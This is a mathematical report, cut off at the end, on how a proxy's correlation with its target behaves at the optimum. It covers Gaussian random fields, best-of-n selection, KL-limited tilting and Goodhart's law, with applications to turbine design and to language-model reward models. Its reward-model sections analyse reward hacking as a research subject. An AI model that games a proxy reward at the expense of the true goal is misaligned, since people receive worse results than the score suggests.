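# How the correlation between a proxy and its target changes at the optimum of high-dimensional random functions

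## Proxy and target as random functions

A proxy is a quantity that someone maximises in place of the quantity they care about, the target, usually because the target is too hard or too vague to measure directly. For example, *Bayesian learning of orthogonal embeddings for multi-fidelity Gaussian Processes* (Tsilifis, Pandita and colleagues, 2020) describes the last-stage blade of an industrial gas turbine, whose shape depends on 85 numbers: twelve for each of seven cross-sections and one for the blade's lean. Simulating the airflow on a fine mesh gives a shape's efficiency accurately but slowly. The same simulation on a coarse mesh is faster but less accurate. Suppose the two simulations agree fairly well on shapes picked at random, and an engineer searches with the coarse simulation alone and keeps the shape that scores highest. The engineer wants to know how efficient that shape will be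 on the fine mesh, and whether it resembles the shape that a search on the fine mesh would have found.

The variable x is a point in the space of options (a blade shape, say), and d is the number of coordinates that specify it. The target V(x) is the function one wants to be large, the proxy U(x) is the function that the search maximises, and the error is W(x) = U(x) − V(x). The error depends on x, since a coarse mesh may overestimate the performance of some shapes and underestimate that of others. The correlation of U and V at a typical point, one not selected for its score, is ρ. The highest-scoring point is not typical, and for arbitrary functions ρ alone does not determine V there. One point among a great many contributes almost nothing to a correlation, so V at the proxy's best point could be excellent or terrible and ρ would hardly change.

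### Random functions in place of unknown ones

To get an answer one has to say what sort of functions U and V are, and the usual way is to treat them as random. Nothing about a blade's efficiency is random, of course; physics fixes it. The randomness describes what the engineer does not know before running the simulation. *Deep Intrinsic Coregionalization Multi-Output Gaussian Process Surrogate with Active Learning* (2025), a paper on statistical stand-ins for simulators, gives the assumption in its standard form: the response is one realisation of a random process whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A random function of this kind is a Gaussian random field, or Gaussian process. Its mean and its covariance function,

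k(x, y) = Cov(U(x), U(y)),

fix it completely. If k depends only on the distance between x and y, the field is isotropic. A common choice, and the working example in the review *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* (2011), is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / ℓ²),

where ℓ is the correlation length, the distance over which values of the field stay strongly correlated. At distance ℓ the correlation has dropped to 0.37, and at twice that distance to 0.02. A field with small ℓ is rugged and one with large ℓ is gentle.

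The covariance function also measures how similar two points are. Chatterjee (2008), in *Chaos, Concentration, and Multiple Valleys*, treats two points of a Gaussian field as drastically different when the covariance between them is very small compared with the variance at a single point. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the overlap, which is 1 for identical points and near 0 for drastically different ones.

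An expectation over random functions is an average over many pairs of U and V, whereas the engineer has one pair. The average can still describe a single pair because some quantities hardly vary from one draw to the next. Chatterjee starts from the known result that the variance of the maximum of a Gaussian field never exceeds the largest variance at a single point, and that large departures from the expected maximum are exponentially rare. If a field has variance 1 everywhere and its expected maximum is 30, the maximum of one draw lies between 26 and 34 with probability above 99.9 per cent. Averages over the model are therefore informative about a single draw when the maximum is many standard deviations high, as it often is when d is large. They do not show whether the engineer's function is a fair draw from the model. If real blades stall beyond a certain angle and the covariance function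 does not account for stalling, the average is over the wrong functions, however large d is.

Proxy and target are assumed to be jointly normal largely for convenience, but there is also recent evidence for the assumption. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models, which are networks that score a language model's outputs, on preferences from a much larger model that stood in for the true judge. As they varied the amount of preference data, the true score reached by optimising the trained models grew much as it would when choosing among independent Gaussian values using noisy comparisons. Their formula for this growth fitted with R² between 97 and 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence than a test of joint normality, since other distributions with similar tails would give a similar growth curve.

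### Four meanings of "correlation at the optimum"

"The correlation at the proxy's best point" can mean any of four quantities, and what happens to it can differ a great deal depending on which is meant. Here p is the proxy's best point and t is the target's.

An engineer who has to build the blade cares most about the value retained, the expected target value at the proxy's optimum divided by the expected maximum of the target:

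value retained = E[V(p)] / E[V(t)].

When U and V are measured from their averages, a value retained of 0.8 means that the chosen blade improves on an average blade by 80 per cent as much as the best blade would. The overlap of p and t, called location shared below, measures how closely the chosen blade resembles the best one. A landscape with many peaks of nearly equal height can have a high value retained and almost no location shared.

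Statisticians tend to take the correlation at the optimum to mean the correlation among the options with high proxy scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines it by computing the correlation between proxy and target within the fraction α of options with the highest proxy scores, then letting α shrink towards zero. The definition uses a group of options because a single point has no spread, so its correlation is undefined.

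Finally, the correlation between the slopes of the proxy and the target matters when an optimizer climbs the proxy step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this geometrically for policies. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true reward if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest. This holds until the path reaches the boundary of the feasible region and has to turn. The online commentary *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* distinguishes "misshapen gradients" from "unforeseen maxima", since a reward can have its global optimum in the right place and still have local gradients that point the wrong way.

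### What a search that sees only the proxy obtains

In the simplest model, one identity gives the value retained, and the later cases are easiest to understand as departures from that model. The derivation below is worked out from the definitions, not taken from a source.

Take U and V jointly normal and standardised, with mean 0 and variance 1 at every point, and let them share one covariance shape:

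Cov(U(x), U(y)) = Cov(V(x), V(y)) = k(x, y), and Cov(V(x), U(y)) = ρ k(x, y).

Two functions whose covariances have the same shape can still have their peaks in quite different places. Geostatisticians call the assumption of a shared shape intrinsic coregionalization. *Multitask Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2026) describes it as allowing maps to differ in amplitude, offset and noise, while the same length scales govern how each varies over space.

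Now subtract from V the part that U predicts, and rescale what is left:

R(x) = (V(x) − ρU(x)) / √(1 − ρ²).

For any two points x and y, the covariance of R(x) with U(y) is (ρk(x, y) − ρk(x, y)) / √(1 − ρ²) = 0. The functions are jointly normal, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence, so R is independent of the whole function U and not merely of its value at the same point. The covariance of R(x) with R(y) is (k − 2ρ²k + ρ²k) / (1 − ρ²) = k, so R is a fresh field of the same kind as U and V. Rearranging,

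V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) R, with R independent of U.

Chatterjee's standard way to perturb a Gaussian field has the same form, with ρ = e^(−t) for a perturbation of size t. His theorems about how far the best point moves therefore also apply to proxies.

Let a search look at U as much as it likes, perhaps with some random choices of its own, and return a point z. The search never saw R, so R(z) has mean 0 whatever U looked like. It follows that

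E[V(z) | U, z] = ρU(z), and on average E[V(z)] = ρ E[U(z)].

The search obtains a target value of ρ times the proxy score it reaches. This holds for random sampling, exhaustive search and gradient methods. If the search finds the proxy's true maximum, it obtains exactly ρ times the best available target value, because U and V have the same covariance and hence the same expected maximum. If it reaches only 70 per cent of that maximum, it obtains 0.7ρ times the best available. The dimension and the correlation length affect how high the maximum is and how hard it is to find, but not the ratio of target value to proxy score.

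In a single case, the target value at z varies around ρU(z) with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). If ρ = 0.6, the expected target value is 1.8 for a proxy score of 3 and 18 for a score of 30, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases. High dimension helps the engineer in this one respect, because when scores are large, the average is close to a forecast for an individual blade.

If the fields are smooth, the decomposition also applies to their slopes. Differentiating it gives ∇V = ρ∇U + √(1 − ρ²)∇R, so at a typical point each component of the target's slope has correlation ρ with the same component of the proxy's slope. At a peak of U in the interior of the space, ∇U is zero and only the R term remains. The target almost certainly still slopes there, so some small change to the winning blade would improve the target, but nobody can tell which change from U alone.

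### The target-plus-noise form

It is often more natural to start from the error and write U = V + W, with W independent of V. Suppose V and W have constant variances and share one covariance shape k. Then Cov(V(x), U(y)) = Var(V) k(x, y), while Cov(U(x), U(y)) = (Var(V) + Var(W)) k(x, y), and the same argument gives

E[V(z) | U, z] = s U(z), with s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(W)).

The number s is the shrinkage factor. The correlation in this model is ρ = √s, which agrees with the formula 1/√(1 + ε²) in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, where ε² is Var(W)/Var(V). The shrinkage factor is therefore ρ² in raw units and ρ in standardised ones. If the target and error have equal variance, s = 0.5, so at a proxy score of 10 the expected target value is 5. The value retained is 0.71, however, because the noise also makes the proxy's maximum √2 times the target's.

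Shrinkage can be severe in practice. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automated search for better language model prompts, applies the same factor to the measured gains of the variants it tried. The variants' true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 per cent, and the average measurement error was 3.05 per cent. These give a shrinkage factor of about 0.28 (own arithmetic), so a variant that appears to beat the average by 6 points should have a true advantage of less than 2 points on average.

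Shrinkage of the raw score is not universal, because it depends on what the error is independent of. For the turbine, Tsilifis and colleagues use a model that goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in which the accurate output equals a constant times the cheap output plus a remainder independent of the cheap output; *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) links cheap and accurate climate models in the same way. For the blade they set the constant to 1. An engineer who accepts that model should expect no disappointment: the fine simulation will on average confirm the coarse score. A formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, covers both situations. For jointly normal V and W with covariance c, the expected target among very high scorers is the proxy threshold multiplied by

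(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(W) + 2c).

The factor is s when c = 0 and 1 when c = −Var(W), which makes the error independent of the proxy. Even in the second case, the engineer misses what the remainder could have contributed, and the value retained is still ρ if the functions share one covariance shape. The engineer can choose between the models by regressing fine scores on coarse scores over random shapes, which estimates the factor directly.

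### When the identity fails

The identity depends on joint normality, a single covariance shape and constant variance. The derivation uses each condition at a specific step, and the later cases relax them.

Under joint normality, zero covariance implies independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case without joint normality, in which the target has an exponential distribution and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the target is small. The expected target then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the proxy score rises.

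The shared shape ensured that R was uncorrelated with U everywhere, which is slightly more than the ρ-times-proxy rule needs. Tsilifis and colleagues state the weaker requirement as a Markov property: once the proxy's value at x is known, its values at other points add no information about the target at x. Under this requirement, the remainder can have its own correlation lengths, but the target's expected maximum may then differ from the proxy's, and the value retained may no longer equal ρ. The Markov property fails in the target-plus-noise form when the target and error have different shapes. For instance, if the error varies over shorter distances than the target, a narrow spike in U is mostly error and a broad hill is mostly target, so the values of U around a point add information about the target there, even when U at that point is known (see the section on slopes and curvature).

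Constant variance prevented the search from drifting towards places where the proxy is unreliable. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows what can happen without it by constructing a predictive model that is accurate on average, stable and calibrated, but whose errors sit where data are sparse. The optimiser moves into that region, and none of the predicted gain is real. Average accuracy, like ρ, describes typical points rather than the ones a maximiser reaches.

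### Regressional Goodhart

The shrinkage in the target-plus-noise model is usually called regressional Goodhart, a term from Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define it as the effect by which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They distinguish it from extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They also say that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. This is right for their model, in which the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, but too strong as a general claim about the gap between score and result, as the turbine model with its constant of 1 shows.

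*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect is not Goodhart's law, because the law describes a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, whereas in the regressional case the relation between U and V is the same at the top as anywhere else. The Gaussian model largely supports this. The line E[V | U] = ρU holds at every value of U, but the correlation coefficient falls within the selected group because selection leaves little spread in U and does not reduce the spread due to R. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the decomposition, for standardised U and V with ρ = 0.9.

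| Options kept | Mean proxy score | Mean target value | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| Top millionth | 4.95 | 4.45 | 0.36 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation goes to zero extremely slowly in the normal case, and they call the result a very weak Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign because the expected target keeps rising. A falling correlation among top candidates is therefore poor evidence that optimisation has gone too far. In the table, the target gains more than two standard deviations between the top hundredth and the top millionth, while the correlation drops by a third.

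## Choosing from a list of independent candidates

Suppose the engineer draws N blade shapes at random, runs the coarse simulation on each and keeps the one with the best score. The shapes are so different that the score of one gives no information about another. In the Gaussian model, this means k(x, y) = 0 for any two different candidates, so the list consists of N independent pairs (U, V), each bivariate normal with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ. The result depends only on N and ρ, not on dimension or correlation length. Best-of-n sampling from a language model has the same form, and the next section uses KL divergence to measure how far it moves the model's output.

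### The winning score and the target value that comes with it

An upper bound on the expected highest score takes one line. For any λ > 0,

exp(λ E[max U]) ≤ E[exp(λ max U)] ≤ N exp(λ²/2).

The first inequality is Jensen's. The second bounds the largest of N positive terms by their sum, and each term has expectation exp(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max U] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

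The bound is also accurate to leading order. A standard normal variable exceeds a large u with probability close to exp(−u²/2) / (u√(2π)). If u is slightly below the bound, at (1 − δ)√(2 ln N), then about N^(1 − (1 − δ)²) candidates exceed it, up to a logarithmic factor. That number grows without limit as N grows, so the maximum almost certainly exceeds u.

Convergence is slow, however. For a million candidates, √(2 ln N) is 5.26, while the true expected maximum is 4.86. The usual correction subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)), which gives 4.77.

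By the identity of the previous section, the winner's expected target value is ρ times its expected score, or about ρ√(2 ln N), and the variance left over once the score is known is 1 − ρ², whatever the length of the list. Own calculations give these figures:

| Candidates | √(2 ln N) | Expected highest proxy score | Expected target of the winner, ρ = 0.9 | Expected target of the winner, ρ = 0.5 |
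|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand | 3.72 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |
| Million | 5.26 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 2.43 |
| Billion | 6.44 | 6.09 | 5.48 | 3.04 |

When candidates are sorted by proxy score, statisticians call each candidate's target value the concomitant of its proxy score. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, studied where the concomitant ranks among all the target values and tabulated its expected rank for the bivariate normal. In a list of a million candidates with ρ = 0.9, the median number that score higher on the target than the one with the highest proxy score is about six. The mean is about 40, because the candidate with the highest proxy score occasionally has an unusually low R, the part of the target that the proxy does not predict (own numerical estimates).

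### The correlation among high scorers

Now let the engineer keep every candidate with a proxy score above a threshold u. Write s² for the variance of U within this group. Since R is independent of U, selecting on U leaves the variance of R at 1. From V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) R it follows that, within the group,

Cov(U, V) = ρs² and Var(V) = ρ²s² + 1 − ρ².

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

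correlation above u = ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²).

To evaluate s, let h(u) = φ(u) / (1 − Φ(u)), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The mean of U above the threshold is h. Integration by parts gives a mean square of 1 + uh, so s² = 1 + uh − h².

About one candidate in 740 exceeds u = 3, for which h = 3.283, s² = 0.0706 and s = 0.266. With ρ = 0.9, the numerator is 0.239 and the denominator is √(0.057 + 0.19) = 0.497, so the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.48. The expected target among these candidates is 0.9 × 3.283 = 2.95. At u = 4, the correlation falls further to 0.41, but the expected target rises to 3.80.

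The correlation falls, as in the earlier table, because selection narrows the spread of U, here roughly as 1/u. The same narrowing makes the expected target respond more strongly to a higher threshold. Differentiating h gives h′ = h² − uh = 1 − s², so when the engineer raises the threshold, the expected target rises at the rate

ρ(1 − s²) per unit of threshold.

The rate is 0.64ρ at u = 0 and 0.93ρ at u = 3. As s² goes to zero, the correlation vanishes and the rate approaches its maximum, ρ. The correlation among the best candidates can therefore vanish while further selection still affects the target as strongly as it ever did.

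Long searches do slow down, but this is because high proxy scores become scarce. At ρ = 0.9, going from a thousand candidates to a million adds 1.46 to the winner's expected target value, and going from a million to a billion adds 1.10. An engineer who could run the fine simulation on every shape would face the same scarcity.

The low correlation does matter for ranking the shortlist. Among candidates above 3, the correlation is 0.48, so the proxy accounts for only 23 per cent of the variance of the target. The coarse score is therefore a weak reason to prefer one shortlisted blade over another.

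### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify cases by the correlation within the top fraction α as α shrinks. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation is near zero and a strong one if it is negative. In an "infinite" case, the expected target itself goes to minus infinity. For a normal target with variance 1 and an independent normal error with variance ε², they prove that the correlation behaves like

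1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

This is the previous subsection's formula for large thresholds. The square root approximates the threshold u in standard units, s is close to 1/u, and 1/ε equals ρ/√(1 − ρ²). The correlation declines so slowly that, for ρ = 0.9, reducing it to 0.1 would require keeping only about one candidate in 10⁹² (own calculation).

Their proof also shows that, as the threshold rises, the variances of V and W within the selected group both tend to ε²/(1 + ε²), and their covariance tends to −ε²/(1 + ε²). Target and error are independent in the full list, but they become almost perfectly negatively correlated among the selected candidates. This happens because V + W hardly varies among them, so a candidate with a higher target value must have a lower error.

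A classification by correlation alone cannot separate a search that has stopped working from one that still works. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore add the expected target to the definitions:

| Class | Correlation above the threshold | Expected target as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a bound short of its maximum |
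| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

They prove that when the target and error are jointly normal, the correlation falls in inverse proportion to the threshold, whatever the covariance of target and error, while the expected target grows in proportion to the threshold. A normal variable has no upper limit, so the expected target grows without bound, and the case counts as benign.

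Their lemma assumes that the target has a larger variance than the error, but the conclusion holds under a weaker condition. The growth factor quoted in the previous section is positive whenever Var(V) + Cov(V, W) is positive, that is, whenever proxy and target are positively correlated at typical points. For example, a proxy with ρ = 0.1, whose independent error has 99 times the variance of the target, is also benign. The winner's target value is only a tenth of the best available, but it still increases with more selection.

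The boundaries between the classes are less sharp than in the table. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition of the first class requires only that the correlation be positive beyond some threshold. The Gaussian correlation is positive at every finite threshold, so the Gaussian case meets both the first definition and the second. The first definition is presumably meant to require a correlation that stays away from zero. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the label "benign Goodhart" in yet another way, for cases where the target has a heavier tail than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary classifies a heavy-tailed target with a light-tailed error as no Goodhart at all.

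Unlike in the Gaussian case, stricter selection eventually stops helping in an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the independent error has an exponential distribution. Once the threshold exceeds 1, no candidate can pass on its target value alone. Because the exponential distribution has no memory, the amount by which a successful candidate overshoots the threshold has the same distribution whatever its target value. The correlation above the threshold is then exactly zero, and the expected target stays constant however far the threshold rises. If the error has mean 0.1, that constant is 0.90 (own arithmetic).

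In the exponential case the slope of target on proxy has dropped to zero, while in the Gaussian case it is still ρ. To judge whether a search is worth continuing, one can estimate this slope, or measure the target on a few candidates from the top 1% and a few from the top 0.1% and compare the averages. The correlation within either group is not enough to decide this.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with ρ = 0.9 it may be counter-productive to be more selective than the top 49 per cent. Their warning concerns errors with thicker tails than the normal distribution (see the section on learned reward models). An engineer who applied it to a Gaussian list would get an expected target of 0.73, while choosing the candidate with the highest proxy value out of a million would give 4.38.

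Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that a negative covariance between target and error raises the expected target above a given threshold, although it lowers the correlation there. In a list of fixed length, it can instead lower the expected target of the candidate with the highest proxy score. That expected value is ρ times the expected best target in the list, whatever the proxy's units. For example, if the target has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, then with zero covariance the expected target rises by 0.80 per unit of proxy score, and ρ is 0.894. With a covariance of −0.2, it rises by 0.94 per unit, but high scores are rarer because the proxy's spread is narrower, and ρ is only 0.868 (own calculation).

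### Whether one candidate tops both lists

Distinct candidates have overlap 0, so the location shared, meaning the expected overlap between the proxy's best candidate and the target's best, is the probability that the two are the same. *Probabilities of concurrent extremes* (2015) uses the term "sample concurrence probability" for the chance that a single observation supplies all the maxima. *Concomitants of extremes* (1998) investigates the limit of this probability for a range of joint distributions.

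For the bivariate normal, a short argument gives the leading exponent. Let b be the level that one candidate in N exceeds on average, so that b² is about 2 ln N. The winner of each list lies close to b. The chance that one candidate wins both is therefore roughly N times the probability that a given candidate has both U and V above b. The joint density is proportional to

exp(−(u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (2(1 − ρ²))).

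Within the region where both coordinates are at least b, the density is highest at the corner u = v = b. The exponent there is −2b²(1 − ρ) / (2(1 − ρ²)), which simplifies to −b²/(1 + ρ). Substituting b² = 2 ln N gives N^(−2/(1+ρ)), and multiplying by N gives

P(same winner) ≈ N^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The same exponent appears in the extreme-value literature. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012) reviews a measure of tail dependence, 2 ln P(U > u) / ln P(U > u, V > u) − 1, whose limit for a Gaussian pair is ρ. The joint tail probability is therefore P(U > u) raised to the power 2/(1 + ρ), to leading order. The paper traces the result to *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960), which gave a necessary and sufficient condition for what is now called asymptotic independence, in which the probability that V exceeds u, given that U does,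 goes to zero as u rises. Every bivariate normal with ρ < 1 meets this condition, so in a long enough list the candidate with the highest proxy value is almost certainly not the one with the highest target value.

For a million candidates, the exponent alone gives a probability of 0.48 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.5. These figures are too high because they leave out factors that are not close to 1, mainly (ln N)^(−ρ/(1+ρ)). Numerical integration of the full expression gives about 0.2 and 0.004 (own estimates). The exponent is more useful for comparing long lists than for predicting the probability for a single list.

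"Asymptotic independence" is also a misleading description of lists of practical size. In a list of a million candidates, the same candidate ranks first on both proxy and target with probability about one in five at ρ = 0.9, compared with one in a million if the two were independent. The exponent depends on the product of 1 − ρ and ln N, so 1 − ρ has to shrink like 1/ln N to keep the probability steady as the list grows. Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather (2012) recount Hüsler and Reiss's corresponding theorem that if the correlation approaches 1 at the right speed as the sample grows, the joint distribution of the two maxima converges to a member of a family that runs from complete dependence to independence.

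Suppose the candidates arrive one at a time, and call a candidate a complete record if it beats all earlier ones on both proxy and target. By symmetry, the Nth candidate is a complete record with probability 1/N times the chance that one of the first N candidates is best on both, or about N^(−2/(1+ρ)). *Records from a multivariate normal sample* (Gnedin, 1998) studies the asymptotics of this probability. For ρ < 1 these probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one there is a last complete record. After it, new proxy records keep arriving forever, but none of them is also a target record. *On Multivariate Records from Random Vectors with Independent Components* (2017) cites a theorem of Goldie and Resnick that, for two-dimensional distributions in general, the number of complete records is finite exactly when the limiting extremes are independent.

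The target's best candidate may rank near the top of the proxy's list even when it isn't first. In a list of a million with ρ = 0.9, it is among the proxy's top 100 about nine times in ten (own numerical estimate). An engineer who runs the coarse simulation on all million shapes, and the fine one on the 100 that it ranks highest, will therefore usually find the best blade in the list. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) treats the general problem behind such two-stage searches, which is the joint limiting distribution of the largest concomitants in different subsets of a sample.

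## Optimising a Gaussian proxy under a limit on KL divergence

An engineer with a list keeps one winner, but training a language model against a reward model changes a whole distribution. Before training, the model gives some probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training moves probability towards responses with high proxy scores. Here x is a response, U(x) is the reward model's score, and V(x) is the response's true quality, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls the gold reward. Write P₀ for the starting distribution and P for the optimised one. The KL divergence

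KL(P‖P₀) = E_P[ln(P(x) / P₀(x))]

measures in nats how far P has moved. Hilton and Gao's post *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), on the website of OpenAI, gives a useful reference point: restricting P₀ to a subset of responses costs minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. Keeping the best thousandth therefore costs ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Developers limit the divergence because a small value implies that the model has largely kept the abilities it started with, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain.

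In this setting, U and V are fixed functions and the model's response x is random. "Jointly normal" now means that (U(x), V(x)) is bivariate normal when x is drawn from P₀.

### Why tilting makes the best use of a KL budget

Exponential tilting reweights the starting distribution by exp(λU):

P_λ(x) = P₀(x) exp(λU(x)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = E₀[exp(λU)],

where E₀ is the expectation under P₀ and a larger λ means stronger optimisation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives it as the solution to the problem of maximising the mean proxy score within a KL limit. To see why, take any other distribution P and expand its divergence from P_λ:

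KL(P‖P_λ) = KL(P‖P₀) − λE_P[U] + ln Z(λ).

A KL divergence is never negative, so

E_P[U] ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln Z(λ)) / λ,

with equality when P = P_λ. A rival distribution whose divergence from P₀ is no larger than that of P_λ therefore cannot have a higher mean proxy score. The argument needs a finite Z(λ) but no normality.

For normal scores, everything has a closed form (own derivation). Measure U and V from their starting averages and let their standard deviations be σ_U and σ_V. Completing the square gives

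exp(−u²/(2σ_U²) + λu) = exp(λ²σ_U²/2) · exp(−(u − λσ_U²)²/(2σ_U²)).

Tilting thus moves the mean of U to λσ_U² and leaves its spread alone, and ln Z(λ) = λ²σ_U²/2. The divergence is the tilted average of λU − ln Z(λ):

KL = λ²σ_U² − λ²σ_U²/2 = λ²σ_U²/2.

The target is (ρσ_V/σ_U)U plus a remainder independent of U. Reweighting by U does not affect the remainder, so the mean of V rises by ρσ_Vσ_Uλ. Since λσ_U = √(2·KL),

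target gain = ρσ_V √(2·KL).

With 8 nats and ρ = 0.8, the target gains 0.8 × √16 = 3.2 standard deviations, while a perfect proxy would give 4.

No algorithm can gain more than 4 with a KL divergence of 8 nats. Replacing U with V in the inequality above shows that the gain of any P is at most KL/λ + λσ_V²/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ_V, where it equals σ_V√(2·KL). Mroueh proves the same bound for any reward with sub-Gaussian tails (no heavier than those of a normal distribution). Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to the KL divergence, so the bound allows more improvement when the starting model occasionally produces outstanding responses.

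Optimising the proxy therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the best possible gain in the target at every KL budget, the same fraction as for the maximum of a shared-shape field and for a list. Reaching a given gain in the target takes 1/ρ² times the divergence that a perfect proxy would need. With ρ = 0.8, for example, a gain of 4 takes 12.5 nats instead of 8.

### The correlation depends on how one selects

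Tilting a bivariate normal distribution shifts its mean but leaves the variances and covariance unchanged, so the correlation between proxy and target among the model's responses stays exactly ρ however large the KL divergence. Keeping only responses above a threshold lowers the correlation, as given by the truncation formula in the previous section. This report's own calculations below compare three methods at a divergence of 8 nats, with standardised scores and ρ = 0.8.

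| Method | Mean proxy score | Mean target value | Spread of proxy scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilting, λ = 4 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-n, n about 8,100 | 3.80 | 3.04 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Top 1 in 2,981 | 3.66 | 2.93 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The three methods reach similar target values with the same proxy, but the correlation between proxy and target ranges from 0.31 to 0.80 across the methods. Readers therefore can't learn anything about the proxy from a report that "the correlation fell to 0.3 under optimisation" unless the report also names the selection method.

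Tilting has the highest average target value but also the widest spread. A tenth of its responses fall below 1.9, compared with about 2.1 under the threshold rule. Someone who cares more about the worst responses than about the average might therefore prefer the threshold rule.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from P₀ and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from P₀ follows from the winner's rank. Suppose that scores never tie, and let q be the fraction of responses under P₀ that score below a given response. For one draw from P₀, q is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is nqⁿ⁻¹. Hence

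KL = ∫₀¹ nqⁿ⁻¹ ln(nqⁿ⁻¹) dq = ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln q under this density is −1/n. Mroueh's proof has the same structure but uses exponential variables in place of uniform ones.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound when the set of responses is finite, although researchers long treated it as exact for language models. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better response almost every time, so the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate as long as the same response rarely turns up twice among the n draws. If no response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. δ is usually tiny for long responses, but the formula can greatly overestimate the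 divergence for one-word answers or for prompts to which the model nearly always gives the same reply.

For n = 1000, the formula gives a KL divergence of 5.91 nats. The highest of 1000 standard normal scores is 3.24 on average, so with ρ = 0.8 best-of-n gains about 2.6 standard deviations of target value. Tilting at the same divergence gains 0.8 × √11.82, or 2.75, so best-of-n gains about 6 per cent less.

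Some theoretical work describes the two methods as asymptotically equivalent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, for responses of length m, if n grows exponentially with m, the divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.38 for one method and 0.80 for the other, because the divergence can grow with m and still vanish when divided by m. In the table's example, the identity used to prove that tilting is optimal gives a divergence of 8 − 4 × 3.80 + 8 = 0.8 nats between the two distributions. For normal scores, this divergence grows roughly like ½ ln ln n, which is negligible compared with ln n (own calculation). The two methods give the same average score to leading order but different spreads, and the spread determines the correlation.

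### A finite list freezes

The normal distribution has no upper limit, so the gain ρσ_V√(2·KL) grows without bound as the KL divergence increases. With a finite list of candidates, the gain is limited because one candidate has the highest proxy score. Suppose P₀ is uniform over N candidates with independent standard normal proxy scores. The tilted distribution gives candidate i a probability proportional to exp(λU_i). Its divergence from P₀ is ln N minus its entropy, so the divergence cannot exceed ln N.

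Physicists call this system the random energy model. According to the review *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021), Derrida introduced it in 1980 as an exactly solvable, extreme simplification of a spin glass, a magnet with randomly conflicting interactions. The energy of a state is minus its score, and the temperature is 1/λ.

As the previous section showed, a long list has many candidates with scores a little below √(2 ln N) and practically none above it. Tilting concentrates the probability on scores near λ. While λ is below λ_c = √(2 ln N), many candidates have such scores and the normal formulas hold. Above λ_c, practically none do, so the probability gathers on the few candidates at the top of the list. Physicists call this change freezing. *Disordered statistical physics in low dimensions* (2017) uses a similar counting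 argument.

A limit stated in *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) makes the argument quantitative. To leading order, ln Z(λ) is λ²/2 below λ_c and λλ_c − ln N above it. The mean proxy score is the derivative of ln Z(λ), and the divergence is λ times that mean minus ln Z(λ). This gives:

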